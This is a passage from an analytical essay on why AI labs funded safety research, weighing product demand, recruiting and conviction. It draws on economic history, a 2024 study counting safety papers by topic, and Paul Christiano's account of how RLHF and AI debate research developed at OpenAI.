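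Economists had a similar argument about innovation in the 1970s. Several studies had concluded that market demand was the main force behind new technology. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed them and found that most defined "demand factors" so broadly that they included influences other than demand. The studies also addressed different questions, so their results didn't support a single conclusion. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that both demand and supply mattered, and objected to explanations based on only one.

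A defender of the demand explanation can reply that companies routinely pay for things their customers never see, such as lawyers, staff canteens and, in some cases, research. American Heritage's *1937 Fifty Years Ago* describes how DuPont, then known for explosives, recruited the chemist Wallace Carothers in 1928 by offering him a raise, excellent assistants and the leadership of a new laboratory for pure science. Carothers worried that he would have to work on commercial projects, but after he arrived, nobody asked how he spent his time. His early papers on large molecules raised DuPont's prestige but not its profits, yet few people would say that DuPont had stopped behaving like a business.

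The critic's answer is that counting hiring as demand defends a different claim. The product-demand account is interesting because it predicts that labs will do safety research when their products need it and won't do much before then. OpenAI's team doesn't fit that prediction, and an account that counts hiring as demand no longer makes it.

The critic is right about this, but the claim about hiring could still be true and is worth testing separately, even though it can't support conclusions about customers. A lab that does safety research to meet customers' needs will neglect it when those customers don't care, while a lab that does it to attract researchers will neglect it when researchers stop caring or become easy to replace, however worried its customers are.

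### Why researchers cared in the first place

A safety team can attract researchers only if some of them already value its work. So the recruiting view raises the question of why they valued it.

The people whose histories we know, such as Jan Leike and Catherine Olsson, usually came to care about AI safety partly through something they had read or friends who worried about AI. Books, websites and nonprofits had spread this concern for years, and none of them depended on an AI company's customers.

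The labs could use safety research to attract researchers only because some people had been convinced by arguments that AGI was dangerous. This is a problem for anyone who says that safety research grew because of the labs' demand for researchers and not because of those arguments.

One possible answer is that every demand explanation takes people's tastes for granted. Marshall could explain why bakers buy ovens without explaining why people get hungry. That answer is fair if we only want to know why a lab paid for a team, but it doesn't help us decide whether demand or ideas brought safety research into the labs, because the taste being taken for granted here is the idea itself.

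Another answer is that a safety team could have attracted researchers who didn't care about AGI. They might have seen the team as a sign of a thoughtful employer, just as some workers in Vanessa Burbano's experiment seem to have seen a charity programme. The recruiting view would then depend much less on earlier arguments about AGI. But a lab could have sent the same signal by working on medical AI or giving money to schools, so this answer doesn't explain why DeepMind and OpenAI chose to study the dangers of AGI.

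The labs may also have created some of the concern about safety. Dario Amodei used his safety papers to persuade sceptical colleagues at OpenAI. If he succeeded, the safety team persuaded some of the people who would later have objected to closing it. This could help explain why OpenAI kept the team, but not why it hired Amodei.

The most promising answer is that demand explains how much safety research was done and where, even if it doesn't explain why anyone wanted it. Without the labs, researchers worried about AI would probably have stayed at universities and nonprofits. The labs' need for staff could explain why some of them got well-paid jobs alongside the people building advanced AI.

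A recruiting motive seems to only partly explain which labs created safety teams. Google Brain and Facebook competed for the same scientists, apparently without setting up AGI safety teams, so leaders' beliefs about AGI probably mattered too.

A recruiting motive may better explain how much safety work a lab did. OpenAI's safety team grew from two people in July 2017 to about six in November 2018, while its whole staff grew from 55 to around 100 by March 2019. The team grew faster than the lab at a time when OpenAI was losing people over pay, as we would expect if it was using safety work to compete for staff. But the team added only about four people, and OpenAI had also just received a large grant from a funder that cared about safety. The evidence would be more convincing if the safety teams at several labs had grown when hiring became harder and shrunk when it became easier.

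According to AcaWiki's summary of *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that demand is necessary but not sufficient for innovation. Demand may not even have been necessary for the early safety teams. DeepMind would probably have had a small team without a recruiting motive, because Legg wanted the research done.

### What each motive predicts about the research

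A lab's motive should also affect what its safety team studies. If leaders want to impress scientists, they should favour work that scientists will see and admire, such as papers at major conferences. If they need the research for products, they should favour methods that will soon improve current systems. If they believe that AGI could cause a catastrophe, they should fund whatever seems most likely to prevent it, even if the work is slow, unglamorous or too dangerous to publish.

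*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is the closest thing to a test, though it covers only a later period. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 into eleven categories, then judged what a company could gain from each kind of research through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful AI. They expected a good reputation for safety to attract both talented staff and customers. The table gives five of the categories.

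| Type of research | Papers | Likely effect on reputation | Likely use in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving how AI learns from human feedback | 31 | Fewer embarrassing answers from chatbots | Large |
| Working out what happens inside a model (mechanistic interpretability) | 19 | Customers barely notice, but it impresses technical recruits | Indirect, possibly large |
| Making AI reliable in unfamiliar situations (robustness) | 10 | Fewer public failures | Important for high-stakes uses |
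| Building AI that misbehaves, to study it ("model organisms") | 1 | Small, and it may alarm people | Small |
| Preventing harm from AI that has the wrong goals (control) | 0 | Mainly among experts | Small, unless it makes more uses possible |

The top of the table fits an explanation based on product need well, since the most popular topic also did the most to make chatbots helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the parts of that topic that were nearly ready to use.

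Interpretability fits the recruiting view better. Delaney and colleagues mention hiring as a possible motive, because AI scientists can recognise impressive work that means nothing to customers. But Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect its particular values and history. Anthropic's researchers also pioneered work on model organisms, which had few obvious benefits for a company. That work seems motivated more by conviction, though it is only one paper.

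These counts are rough. In the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post that links to the study, Arthur Conmy wrote that the study's data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. If he is right, interpretability was more popular than it seems, and Anthropic was less unusual. The judgements about incentives are also the study's own, and they leave out the values of founders and staff because nobody knows how these affect the choice of topic.

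By then all three companies had products, so the results may not apply to 2016. The same is true of a larger study, *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that business incentives increasingly shape what AI companies study. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, but the earliest are from January 2020, the year OpenAI launched its first product.

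The early teams' papers fit the recruiting prediction quite well, because they were public, dealt with ordinary machine learning and had respected authors. But researchers who sincerely cared about safety also had good reasons to write such papers. Amodei, for example, wanted to convince sceptics that safety was a practical subject. The public record also favours publishable work. If DeepMind's team spent half its time on research it considered too dangerous to share, outsiders would still see only the papers.

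### How learning from human preferences reached products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the backflip project, began as safety research and later helped turn GPT-3 into a product. That later use does not by itself show that OpenAI funded the research with products in mind.

Paul Christiano, who led much of the work, gave a different reason in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post he wrote after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected simple versions of the method to fail once AI could do things that people couldn't judge. The fixes he wanted to study all depended on learning from expensive human feedback, so he had to get the basic method working first. He had written about the approach in 2015, before he worked at OpenAI. He recalled that until 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical.

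Christiano wrote his account years later, in reply to people who thought RLHF had done harm by speeding up AI, so he had a reason to stress the safety motive. But his 2015 writing came before OpenAI had hired him for the project, so it is very unlikely that he was responding to its customers. His account is weaker evidence of why OpenAI paid him than of his own motives.

Persuading others seems to have mattered from the beginning. Christiano considered testing the method with feedback simulated by a program, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would be "more compelling". A lab that wanted to impress scientists would have made the same choice, but so would a researcher who wanted others to take up his idea.

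The work moved towards products in stages. In mid-2017, an attempt to apply it to language models wasn't promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team on language models in 2018, and it finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team after Irving left for DeepMind, and a follow-up paper improved the method enough that it seemed ready for commercial use. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and their work grew into a separate team. Customers' needs explain these last steps much better than they explain the first ones.

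DuPont's laboratory had a similar history. It eventually produced nylon, a huge commercial success, but that doesn't show DuPont hired Carothers to invent a fabric for stockings.

The later use of safety research in products is still some evidence about motive, because a lab that chooses research for its products should end up using it in them more often. Suppose half of the safety projects that labs choose for their products end up in one, compared with a fifth of those they choose for other reasons. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI chose its early safety research for products, and then learns that a randomly selected project ended up in one, her estimate should rise to about 38%.

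But people talk about RLHF because it succeeded, so it isn't a random example. If OpenAI had five safety projects, all chosen for the same reason, at least one would probably have proved useful whatever that reason was. Learning only that at least one succeeded should raise her estimate to about 26%. According to AcaWiki, Mowery and Rosenberg had criticised the innovation studies for a similar mistake, because some of them chose their cases by their outcomes.

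A fairer test includes projects that didn't reach a product, such as Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Six years later, Delaney and colleagues still considered debate too undeveloped to help with commercial AI systems. Much the same people started both projects at the same lab, but only one soon became useful to customers. Debate was a strange choice if OpenAI was choosing safety research to help its products.

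Even after ChatGPT's success, people close to the subject disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and had removed a major obstacle to selling language models. Christiano thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because the public could easily use it and hadn't realised how good language models had become.

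The commenter also claimed that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. That claim is too strong, because DeepMind had helped invent the method and was using it in research by 2019. But if the claim is even roughly right, the commercial need for RLHF wasn't enough to make companies develop it, and it came from the few labs where safety researchers already worked.

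Christiano replied that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought that John Schulman, for example, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have tried RLHF or something equally good. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because Schulman cared about safety too.
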